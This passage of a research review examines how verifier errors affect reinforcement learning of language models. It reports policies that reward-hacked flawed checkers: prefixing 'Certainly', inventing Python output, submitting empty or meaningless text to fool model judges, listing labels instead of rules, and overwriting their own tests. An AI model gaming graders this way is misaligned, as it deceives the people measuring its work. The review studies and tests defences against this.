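To test whether ordinary human mistakes have the same effect, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset for translating English questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. The models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower.

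However, correcting a label both removes a misleading example and adds a useful one. The original set contained only 228 good examples and the corrected set 600, so part of the gap may come from having more good data. Training on the 228 alone would separate the two effects. The mathematics experiment has the same ambiguity, since each wrong label replaced a correct one. The decline in pass@k is harder to explain this way, because a lack of good labels shouldn't push a model below its starting performance.

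### Why a plausible wrong label does more harm than a coin toss

Suppose the policy gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and other answers the remaining 30%. The table shows the average advantage that the correct answer and the common wrong answer each receive under three kinds of corruption, ignoring chance variation within the group.

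| Reward for this problem | Correct answer | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each response | 0 | 0 |
| Verdicts flipped on 40% of visits | +0.24 | −0.16 |
| Common mistake is in the answer key | −0.65 | +1.53 |

Updates from coin-toss rewards largely cancel over many responses. Flipped verdicts do damage on a single visit to a problem, when the correct answer gets −1.22, but on most visits the verdicts are right and the correct answer gets +1.22. A wrong label, by contrast, rewards the same mistake on every pass, and the more often the policy already makes that mistake, the more responses the label rewards.

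Half of the policy's wrong answers match the label, so $J$ for this problem is −0.5, compared with zero for the coin toss. If the policy never gave the answer in the wrong label, no response would earn a reward and the problem would not affect training.

The reward curves fit this account. The average training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with clean ones, so the model trained on wrong labels matched its own old mistakes about two and a half times as often as the model trained on clean labels found the right answer. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the corrupted run was going much better.

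Two results don't fit $J$, however. Pass@1 rose when every label was wrong. $J$ is negative in that case on any problem where the policy produces the labelled mistake, so accuracy should have fallen below its starting point. Rewarding the policy just for putting an answer in a box raised pass@1 by as much or more, which suggests that the rise had little to do with which answers were rewarded.

Zhu and Kang's run with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels also does not fit the pattern. The policy should rarely match these labels, so $J$ is close to zero and most groups should produce no update. Yet accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, much worse than with plausible wrong labels. Rare accidental matches may be the cause. When only one response in a group of 16 earns a reward, its advantage is +3.87, so nearly all the learning comes from these matches. Whatever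 the cause, the harm from a wrong label does not depend only on its plausibility.

### Whether the results conflict

The table compares the experiments behind the claims that "an imperfect verifier is good enough" and that "noisy data is destructive". For wrong labels, $J$ is an average over problems, and its range depends on how often the policy's wrong answers match the label.

| Study | Model and task | Corruption | Visits per problem | $J$ | Change from clean, in points |
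|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of questions flipped | At most 1 | 0.2 | −3.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 20% of groups flipped | About 33 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 40% of groups flipped | About 33 | 0.2 | −8.4 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, code | Single responses flipped | 2 | 0.7 | −2.2 |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 10% of labels wrong | 3 | 0.8 to 0.9 | −1.5 |
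| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | All labels wrong | 3 | −1 to 0 | −9.8 |

The results conflict much less when compared at similar noise levels. The 1.5 points lost to 10% wrong labels are well inside the interval that Plesner and colleagues give for 10% flips. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang's five GRPO variants scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, and plain GRPO did about as well as the variants. These losses are similar to those from 40% flips. The optimistic title describes noise of up to about 30%, while the strongest evidence for the pessimistic title comes from training with only wrong labels.

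Gupta and Joshi explain the disagreement by distinguishing random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. Single-attempt scores don't show this difference clearly, but pass@k gives some support. With 40% of groups flipped, Plesner and colleagues' model matched clean training on pass@16, at 0.894, although its pass@1 fell from 0.814 to 0.756. In another experiment, with half the labels wrong, pass@k stayed well below clean training. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and the first had two runs per setting.

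The same percentage of errors can also damage the signal by different amounts. Flipping half the verdicts reduces $J$ to zero, while replacing half the labels leaves it at up to 0.5. Losses vary even at the same $J$. Flipping 40% of verdicts led to a loss of 3.8 points in one experiment and 8.4 in another.

Zhu and Kang object that random flips are unrealistic, because a rule-based checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer. This difference matters most when training repeats problems. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, each problem came up about 33 times, so at a 20% flip rate its verdicts were inverted on 6 or 7 visits and correct on the rest. A wrong answer in the key would have been wrong on every visit, so longer training can't average out such errors as it can random flips.

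## Training runs in which errors follow a pattern

A systematic flaw in the checker can affect thousands of problems, while a wrong entry in the answer key affects only one. The policy can also learn to trigger or avoid the flaw. Researchers have studied such flaws both by planting them in a perfect checker and by training with checkers that had unintended ones.

### Planted errors

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, a successor to the OLMo 2 models, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly. They used a deliberately flawed version of this checker to reward the models and the perfect version to track their true accuracy. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 new sums per step and four responses to each sum. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and could reach about 90% when trained with the perfect checker.

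The table gives pass@1 on 500 new sums after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Accepts half of incorrect responses at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
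| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

A delay means that accuracy rises more slowly than with a perfect checker but reaches a similar level. OLMo's run with random rejections fits this definition only loosely, since it was still 13.5 points behind at the end. Systematic false negatives caused delays because the models learned to avoid them. With the checker that rejected a LaTeX bracket, the model first stopped using the bracket and then learned the sums. Another checker rejected every response in English, so almost no correct response earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task.

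In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls. The checker that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly every response by about step 50. Equal rewards produce no advantages, so learning stopped. In the "Certainly" runs, the models put that word in front of otherwise normal solutions. Qwen kept most of its underlying ability, since it solved 90.0% of the sums within 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

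In a collapse, accuracy falls, often to almost zero. The models rewarded for "python" switched to code reasoning rather than just inserting the word. They wrote Python as part of their solutions, though they could not run it, and then made up the output. Even with 16 attempts, Qwen solved only 4.0% of the sums.

The "python" and "Certainly" results were consistent across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern. $J$ measured at the start of training would have predicted the outcome poorly. It was close to zero for the checker that rejected English, yet both models recovered, and a collapse could begin with very few false positives.

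### Initial frequency and conditional advantage

"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because they appear in different kinds of response. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \text{average of } A_i^* \text{ over responses that contain trigger } t$$

Here $A_i^*$ is the advantage that response $i$ would have under the perfect checker. $C(t)$ is positive if responses containing the trigger tend to be better than the others in their groups, and negative if they tend to be worse.

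The product of $C(t)$ and the trigger's initial frequency, $f$, predicts what happens when training begins to favour the trigger. If an update makes every response containing the trigger 1% more likely, the average of $A^*$ over all responses moves from zero to about $0.01 \times f \times C(t)$. A common trigger that accompanies mistakes therefore lowers accuracy quickly. A trigger that is rare, or equally common in correct and incorrect responses, has little effect at first.

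Gupta and Joshi report that the damage follows this product, but Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and conditional advantage as separate factors. They ran 51 further experiments with OLMo, each rewarding a different three-word phrase. The table shows four of them.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |
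| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |

The trigger with the most negative product led to a collapse, in which the model repeated the prompt's instructions instead of solving the sum. But "let me verify" also has a negative product and did almost no harm, while both phrases with positive products caused a plateau. The product predicts only the initial effect on training, and the final result also depends on whether the trigger spreads. A phrase that accompanies correct answers spreads with them until nearly every response contains it, and the reward then no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A rare phrase that accompanies mistakes may disappear, because the policy learns to solve the sums before the phrase becomes common.

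The effect also depends on how often the checker rewards the trigger. When it rewarded "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. At 80%, training was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy fell for about 100 steps before recovering to a level below that of clean training. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the perfect checker's verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the flawed checker rewards the trigger. A better explanation is how often each kind of answer earns a reward. If the made-up Python answers are nearly always wrong, they earn a reward about half the time when the checker rewards "python" at a 50% rate, so ordinary solutions earn more once their accuracy passes 50%. At 80%, ordinary solutions would need an accuracy above 80%, and if "python" always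 earns a reward, they can never earn more.

Which wrong answers a checker accepts can also matter more than how many it accepts. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted only those above the right answer, or only those below it. This halved the range of accepted mistakes but made the final results worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided checker pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

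The effect of these errors can depend on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, never wrote "python" during the run, so the planted error had no effect. But the same model collapsed with most versions of the checker that accepted approximate answers, while the two base models only plateaued.

### Natural false negatives

Real rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and the runs with planted errors suggest that such mistakes should mainly slow training down. Xu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 mathematics problems for which Prime Verifier was known to reject correct answers. One run used the verifier's rewards unchanged, and in another a small model rechecked its rejections. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 51.82% with the original rewards and 54.46% with the corrected ones.

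Nearly all of this gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. Accuracy on this set rose from 58.64% to 68.68%. The average on the other three benchmarks rose only from 49.5% to 49.7%, and the AMC score fell slightly. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same average rose by 1.6 points.

These small gains may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier also marked the three ordinary benchmarks, whereas language models marked HardVerify-Math. If the model learned from the repaired rewards to give correct answers in forms that Prime Verifier can't read, it would get no credit for them on those three benchmarks.

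Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every response to about 50% of the problems in a batch, while the language models that rechecked its verdicts did so for only 35%. The policy had therefore solved about 15% of the problems at least once without receiving any reward. This gap narrowed later in training, as expected if the errors only delay learning. The large difference on HardVerify-Math suggests more lasting harm for some types of problem. If a checker rejects almost every correct answer of a certain type, and the policy can't avoid this by changing its answer format, the policy has little chance to learn from such problems.

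### Rewards from model judges

Using a model to recheck rejected answers can also introduce exploitable false positives. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR problems with three reward systems. One used only Hugging Face's rule-based checker. The other two also used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recheck answers that the rules rejected, and Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned one of the two judges for this task. To detect false rewards, they used GPT-4o to grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint.

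| Reward | Best average over six benchmarks | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | Close to GPT-4o's verdicts |
| Rules and original judge | 57.3% | Close to GPT-4o's verdicts |
| Rules and fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | Reward jumps, accuracy collapses |

Fine-tuning had raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed set of answers. But around step 450 of the run with this judge, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores did not, and later GPT-4o's scores fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit either a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. Without GPT-4o's scores, the jump in reward could have been mistaken for a breakthrough. Moya and colleagues proved that this kind of independent evidence is necessary.

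The original judge had similar weaknesses, but the policy trained with it never exploited them. In a separate test, single symbols fooled the original judge 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned judge 29.5% of the time, while meaningless text fooled the original judge more often. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. However, both policies started from the same model, and that explanation doesn't account for why only one exploited its judge.

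Whether a run collapses may depend partly on chance. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) repeated training against a model judge with ten random seeds on each of two mathematics datasets. According to Gupta and Joshi, five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed. A single successful run therefore can't show that a judge is safe to train against. In one of the collapsed runs, the model wrote coherent solutions until step 149 but was returning empty responses by step 170. Across both datasets, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs.

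A similar collapse occurred with a much larger judge in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), where Zhao and colleagues also tested judges on near-empty text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 problems with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. By the end, the policy was giving almost the same contentless response to every problem, and the judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct. The judge had ten times as many parameters as the policy and should easily have detected that these responses contained no answer.

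Other runs went wrong in similar ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a model's answers to questions about each response, such as whether it was correct. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to errors from inexpensive verifiers, but in one of its runs the average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one within 40 steps, and the model scored below its baseline. The paper includes no dedicated test for reward hacking, so the cause of the collapse is less certain than in the judge experiments with GPT-4o's marks.

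Judge accuracy still matters to some extent. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than it was before training, and those with 92% or more improved it. But accuracy is only a rough guide, since the more accurate of Huang and colleagues' two small judges was the one that failed.

### A logic checker that tests only the labels

Checkers that don't use a model judge can also produce exploitable false positives. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied the logic benchmark on which some models list labels instead of finding a rule. The model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and others west, and must write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker runs the rule on the trains in the question and compares the results with the correct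 labels, so a response that only lists the eastbound trains ("train 0 goes east" and so on) also passes.

To expose this shortcut, Helff and colleagues built a second checker that renames the trains but keeps their properties the same. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored both models with both checkers throughout.

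In the run with the usual checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The usual checker's score then kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. Because the runs differed only in the checker, they are good evidence that the usual checker caused the shortcut, although there was only one run of each kind and one type of task.

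Helff and colleagues also compared existing models and concluded that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. Their data support a weaker claim, because a model can go through RLVR without learning the shortcut. The models without RLVR never used it, but neither did two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR. The third, Olmo 3.1 32B, used it on 13 of 1,000 tasks. That model had a longer period of reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 32B, so more training may make the shortcut more likely.

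### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang looked for the same kind of exploitation with MBPP's original unit tests, which always accept certain wrong programs. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks, using these tests in five runs and the much larger extended test suite in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the design of the main comparison and the criterion for a harmless result.

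The original tests gave an average training reward 8.37 points higher. On 292 tasks outside the training set, which Zhang graded with extended tests, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set.

Some of the 8.37 points are deserved reward, because the extended tests wrongly reject some programs that the original tests accept. The harm may also look small partly because both versions improved only slightly, by between 2.3 and 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by less on HumanEval. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average improvement, so the result rules out a large loss but not a meaningful slowdown.

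The share of rewards going to programs that failed the extended tests barely changed, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then ran 800-step experiments with two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and again found no growth. The evidence is fairly strong for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, but the Llama-3.2-1B experiment was less sensitive and would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

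The policy had opportunities to exploit the tests. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extended tests, so the update reinforced only those programs. But the mistakes were too varied to reinforce one another. In the largest persistent group of errors, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. The untrained models already made most of these mistakes, which did not become more common even though the tests kept rewarding them.

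A wrong program that passes the tests for one task rarely passes those for another. This fits Li, Pandey and Chen's result with their multiplication model, where an accepted mistake did far more harm when many prompts shared it. Zhang did find signs of local damage, since the Qwen models trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower on the new tasks with leaky tests. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the difference was reversed for DeepSeek-Coder.

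### What makes a systematic error harmful

The table compares the false positives in these runs by how widely a trigger works and whether the policy can use it and still solve the problem.

| False positive | Works on many problems | Compatible with a correct solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Certainly" | Yes | Yes | Plateau |
| The word "python" | Yes | Rarely | Collapse |
| Near-empty responses to judges | Yes | No | Collapse in some runs |
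| Lists of labels instead of a rule | Yes | No | True reward stalls |
| Wrong programs that pass MBPP's tests | No | No | No measurable loss |

The harmful errors all let the policy earn rewards on many problems with one easily learned behaviour. Accuracy can collapse if that behaviour replaces solving the problem. If it can accompany a correct solution, the main effect is that learning stops. Helff and colleagues' logic model does not fit this pattern well, since it listed labels instead of giving a rule, yet its true reward only levelled off. The shortcut may mostly have replaced attempts that would have failed anyway. In their tests of existing models, shortcuts were concentrated on the hardest tasks.

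The policy also has to find what triggers the error. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Khalifa and colleagues on coding tasks where the policy could overwrite its own tests. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to do this. The researchers also fine-tuned six models on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those examples contained the cheat. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

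An experimenter who plants an error knows its trigger and has a perfect checker, so they can measure how common the trigger is at the start of training and how it relates to correctness. With a natural flaw, developers may not know the trigger or have a perfect checker. None of the studies of natural flaws above reports the initial frequency and conditional advantage of the behaviour that the policy used to exploit the flaw, so nobody knows whether these measures would have predicted the failures. The phrases that Egashira and colleagues tested all appeared in 5% to 15% of initial responses. A trigger that initially appears in one response in 10,000 could behave differently, particularly in a long training run.

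Real checkers can also have several flaws that interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the checker that rejected English with the one that rewarded "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed under the same two rules, although rewarding "Certainly" alone had caused only a plateau. Even with both flaws known in advance, the result depended on how each model avoided English.

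## Trials of remedies for verifier errors

Trials of remedies help to show which verifier errors are harmful, because fixing an error can recover only what was lost to it. Most trials cover just one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### Correcting rewards with known error rates

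The simplest remedy is to sample more rollouts per prompt, since random errors average out. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on school mathematics with two small Qwen2.5 models, adding false positives and false negatives at controlled rates. The errors still reduced accuracy, even with many more rollouts. Extra rollouts make each update more reliable, but they don't restore the signal lost to a lower $J$.

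The backward correction adjusts the rewards themselves:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1 and the false-negative rate is 0.2, so $J = 0.7$. A reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct response receives a reward of 1 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages exactly 1. An incorrect response receives a reward of 1 10% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0. The corrected rewards are therefore right on average, although each one is still wrong.

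The two corrected values are $1/J$ apart, so the correction gets noisier as $J$ shrinks. With a false positive rate of 0.4 and a false negative rate of 0.5, $J$ is 0.1 and the values are 6 and −4. A correct response still gets 1 on average, but half the time it gets −4. Errors in the estimated rates also matter more when $J$ is small. If the true $J$ is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, the corrected values are twice as far apart as they should be.

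Standard GRPO would cancel the correction and leave the advantages unchanged, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this either by using Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, or by dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. They calculate this estimate from the variance of the corrected rewards, minus the part due to verdict errors. The estimate is rough because their groups have only five responses. With error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, a group with one rewarded response gives an estimated variance of exactly zero, and the algorithm has to substitute a minimum value.

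The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, before and after correction. They estimated the reward models' error rates on a fifth of the training data.

| Source of errors | $J$ | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| Random flips, 10% FPR and 20% FNR | 0.7 | 69.4% → 71.2% | 59.8% → 71.0% |
| Random flips, 40% FPR and 50% FNR | 0.1 | 48.4% → 56.3% | 35.0% → 38.5% |
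| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% → 73.2% | 52.5% → 59.2% |
| An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model | 0.46 | 72.6% → 74.9% | 64.0% → 68.5% |

The correction helped in every case, by up to 6.7 points with a real reward model. On programming tasks, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than the size of any one gain, because each result comes from a single run. In one set of runs, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but kept GRPO's usual normalisation. Their theory predicts that the correction should then have no effect, but accuracy fell by 3.65 points with one reward model and rose by 0.76 with the other. They read the fall as confirmation that the correction needs both of its parts, but it more likely reflects variation between runs.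 Chance could also help explain why Llama reached 71.0% with corrected rewards but only 65.7% with error-free ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation.

With Dr. GRPO and one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe another group's correction as effectively a change in learning rate. In El Mansouri and colleagues' runs, the multiplication also weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, relative to the reward. They didn't compare the correction with a higher learning rate or a smaller penalty, so it is unknown whether tuning those settings would have worked as well. The correction does seem to do more than make up for the missing clipping in their main runs, because it still added 4.0 to 7.7 points in 50-step tests with ordinary clipping.

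### A correction that needs only the false-negative rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a backward correction and a forward correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It reweights the terms of the update so that, on average, the update points in the same direction as it would without verifier errors.

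A simple weighting with this property subtracts $1 - \text{FNR}$ from each reward. If the false-negative rate is 0.2, rewarded responses get a weight of +0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. The average weight for a correct response is then

$$0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$$

and for an incorrect response, with a false-positive rate of 0.1, it is

$$0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7 = -J$$

The update lowers the probability of incorrect responses, which raises the probability of correct ones because the probabilities must add up to one. The false-positive rate affects the strength of the update, but the trainer doesn't need it to set the weights. These weights stay between −1 and 1, while the backward correction's values grow without limit as $J$ approaches zero. This is consistent with Cai and colleagues' finding that the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier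 noise.

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Gupta and Joshi report sending about 10% of the answers that the rules reject to a small language model for a second opinion. They report that when the checker's false negatives depended on answer format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 for uncorrected training. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

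The forward correction failed on wrong labels built from the model's own errors. Zhu and Kang found that it and other variants performed about as well as plain GRPO when half the labels were wrong. Gupta and Joshi note that it failed even when given the true noise rates.

These corrections assume that the verifier is equally likely to reward any incorrect response to a given problem. A wrong label breaks that assumption. Suppose the label is a mistake that accounts for half of the policy's wrong answers to a problem. The false-positive rate is then 0.5, the false-negative rate is 1, and $J$ is −0.5. With these exact rates, the backward correction turns a reward of 1 into −1 and a reward of 0 into +1. It therefore penalizes the labelled mistake but gives every other wrong answer the same reward as the correct one. In practice, the trainer would use average rates for the whole dataset and would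 not even reverse the sign. Anyone who knew that $J$ was negative for this problem would already know that its label was bad, and could fix or drop it. The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong answer keys was checking the labels again.

### Better checkers as rewards

Instead of correcting for a checker's errors, developers can use a better checker. Three trials tested this mainly against the natural false negatives of rule-based checkers, and all found modest gains. The figures are from Gupta and Joshi:

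- TinyV, the small model that Xu and colleagues built to recheck rejected answers, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.
- The hybrid of rules and a small judge that Huang and colleagues tested added 2.3 points for 25.7% more training time.
- xVerify, a model trained to compare answers, is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying them, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

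The gains are small partly because the policy can learn to write answers that a rule-based checker can read. In the xVerify study, policies learned to put their answers in a box so that Math-Verify would accept them. Once a policy does this, a better checker changes few verdicts.

Correcting the checker's errors also recovers little signal. If a rule-based checker rejects 7% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, $J$ is 0.93. A perfect checker would strengthen the average signal by only about 8%, which might speed up learning without changing final performance. The benefit is larger for problems whose answers a rule-based checker can rarely parse, which are also where checkers differ most clearly in offline tests. TinyV's gain came mostly from a benchmark of such problems.

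Offline accuracy is also a poor predictor of whether a policy can exploit the remaining errors. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on a fixed set of answers, but the policy trained with it collapsed. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge that works through a checklist was less accurate on a standard benchmark than specialised reward models, yet it trained better policies. Any new errors that TinyV makes are false positives, and Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-positive rate is unreported.

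Another approach is to train the judge to resist specific tricks. After its policies collapsed into empty responses, *AdvJudge-Zero* searched for short strings that fooled its judge and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs, and that the hardened judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. A new search still found strings that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that exploitable false positives caused the collapses, but it comes from one policy and one judge.

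### Occasional access to a trusted checker

A trusted checker may be too slow or expensive to use on every step. Egashira and colleagues tested using one only on some steps, alternating a perfect checker with one that had a planted systematic false positive. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For an error that had caused a collapse, using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, but using it on every second step prevented the collapse.

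In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger, and the flawed checker's false-positive rate still rose to 100%, but the policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct solutions. Once the flawed checker rewards every response, only the trusted steps change the policy, and the run behaves like slower training with the perfect checker.

A collapse is probably harder to prevent because the rewarded behaviour replaces correct solutions. Nine steps with a flawed verifier can then undo more than a single step with a trusted verifier restores. If the policy almost stops giving correct answers, there is little for even a perfect verifier to reward.

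Egashira and colleagues worked with arithmetic, where a perfect check takes almost no effort. If a trusted verdict requires an expert's time, using one on half of all steps may be too expensive. They also alternated trusted and flawed verdicts only between whole training steps and did not try mixing them within a step.

### Repairing the worst test suites

Developers can save effort by repairing only the tests that cause the most errors. To find these tests before training, Zhang used the untrained model's programs to score how leaky each MBPP task's original tests were, meaning how prone they were to pass incorrect programs. The scores predicted where training would later produce false positives, which are rewarded programs that fail the extended tests. The rank correlation was 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. The share of false positives was 43.8 percentage points higher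 on leaky training tasks than on clean ones.

Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of these false positives. Zhang did not train a model on a partly repaired set, but partial repair would probably do little for accuracy, since replacing every suite barely changed it. For natural false positives like these, repair helps mainly by making the training reward a better measure of progress.

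The audit worked because the policy kept making the mistakes it had made before training, so the audit would miss an exploit that the policy discovered later. The audit also requires a stronger set of tests for comparison, and developers who have one for every task could train on it instead. The method is more useful when writing better tests takes human effort and developers have to decide where to start.

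Similar repairs can close loopholes that tool-using agents exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, stricter graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success at their tasks. No one has yet tested whether such repairs change what an agent learns in training.

### Auditing a share of the responses

The training record can't show which accepted responses are wrong, so Moya and colleagues add audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted response is correct. They use the results to adjust the update so that accepted mistakes become less likely and correct responses more likely.

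They call the goal selective control, meaning that the probability of an accepted mistake must fall without lowering the probability of a correct response. Reducing only the share of accepted responses that are wrong would not be enough. If the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 90% while that share falls from 40% to 30%, accepted mistakes grow from 20% to 27% of all responses.

The correction achieves selective control at the current policy if it outweighs the verifier's push towards mistakes. Moya and colleagues tested it only on systematic false positives. In simulated bandits, auditing some responses reduced accepted mistakes and increased correctness. In a language model whose accuracy had been falling as its reward rose, the correction reversed the trend.

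The more common a problem is, the fewer audits are needed to notice it. If 1% of accepted responses are wrong, about 300 random audits give a 95% chance of finding one, while five are enough if half are wrong. Random audits are therefore likely to catch an exploit only after it has started to spread. That may be early enough if the policy changes slowly, but one of the *AdvJudge-Zero* policies collapsed within about 20 steps.

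## Experiments that train on random, incorrect and format-only rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, deliberately trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on progressively worse rewards, down to random rewards and rewards for wrong answers. The model's mathematics scores still rose sharply. The same rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo 2 models.

### Five ways to reward a response

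Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems, with no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Each step used 64 problems with 16 responses each, and split the 1,024 responses into eight updates. Between runs, they changed the rule for giving a reward of 1:

- **Ground truth:** the answer matches the answer key.
- **Majority vote:** the answer matches the one the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts, whether or not it is right.
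- **Format:** the response contains a box with something in it.
- **Incorrect:** the answer matches a wrong label. To get these labels, Shao and colleagues ran a majority vote and kept only the problems where the winning answer was wrong.
- **Random:** a coin toss comes up heads, whatever the response contains.

The incorrect-label run was therefore a majority-vote run that excluded the problems where the majority answer was correct. This left it with fewer and probably harder problems, as well as worse labels.

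Shao and colleagues call the majority-vote and format rewards "weak" and reserve "spurious" for the random and incorrect rewards. The format reward carries some information about correctness at first. Of the untrained model's MATH-500 responses, 78.9% contained an answer the grader could read and 49.4% were correct. If the readable answers are the boxed ones, the format reward accepts every correct response and rejects about 42% of the wrong ones, which gives $J \approx 0.42$. Once the policy boxes every answer, $J$ and all advantages are zero.

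### Gains on Qwen2.5-Math

The table shows how many points each run added to the starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +28.8 | +29.1 |
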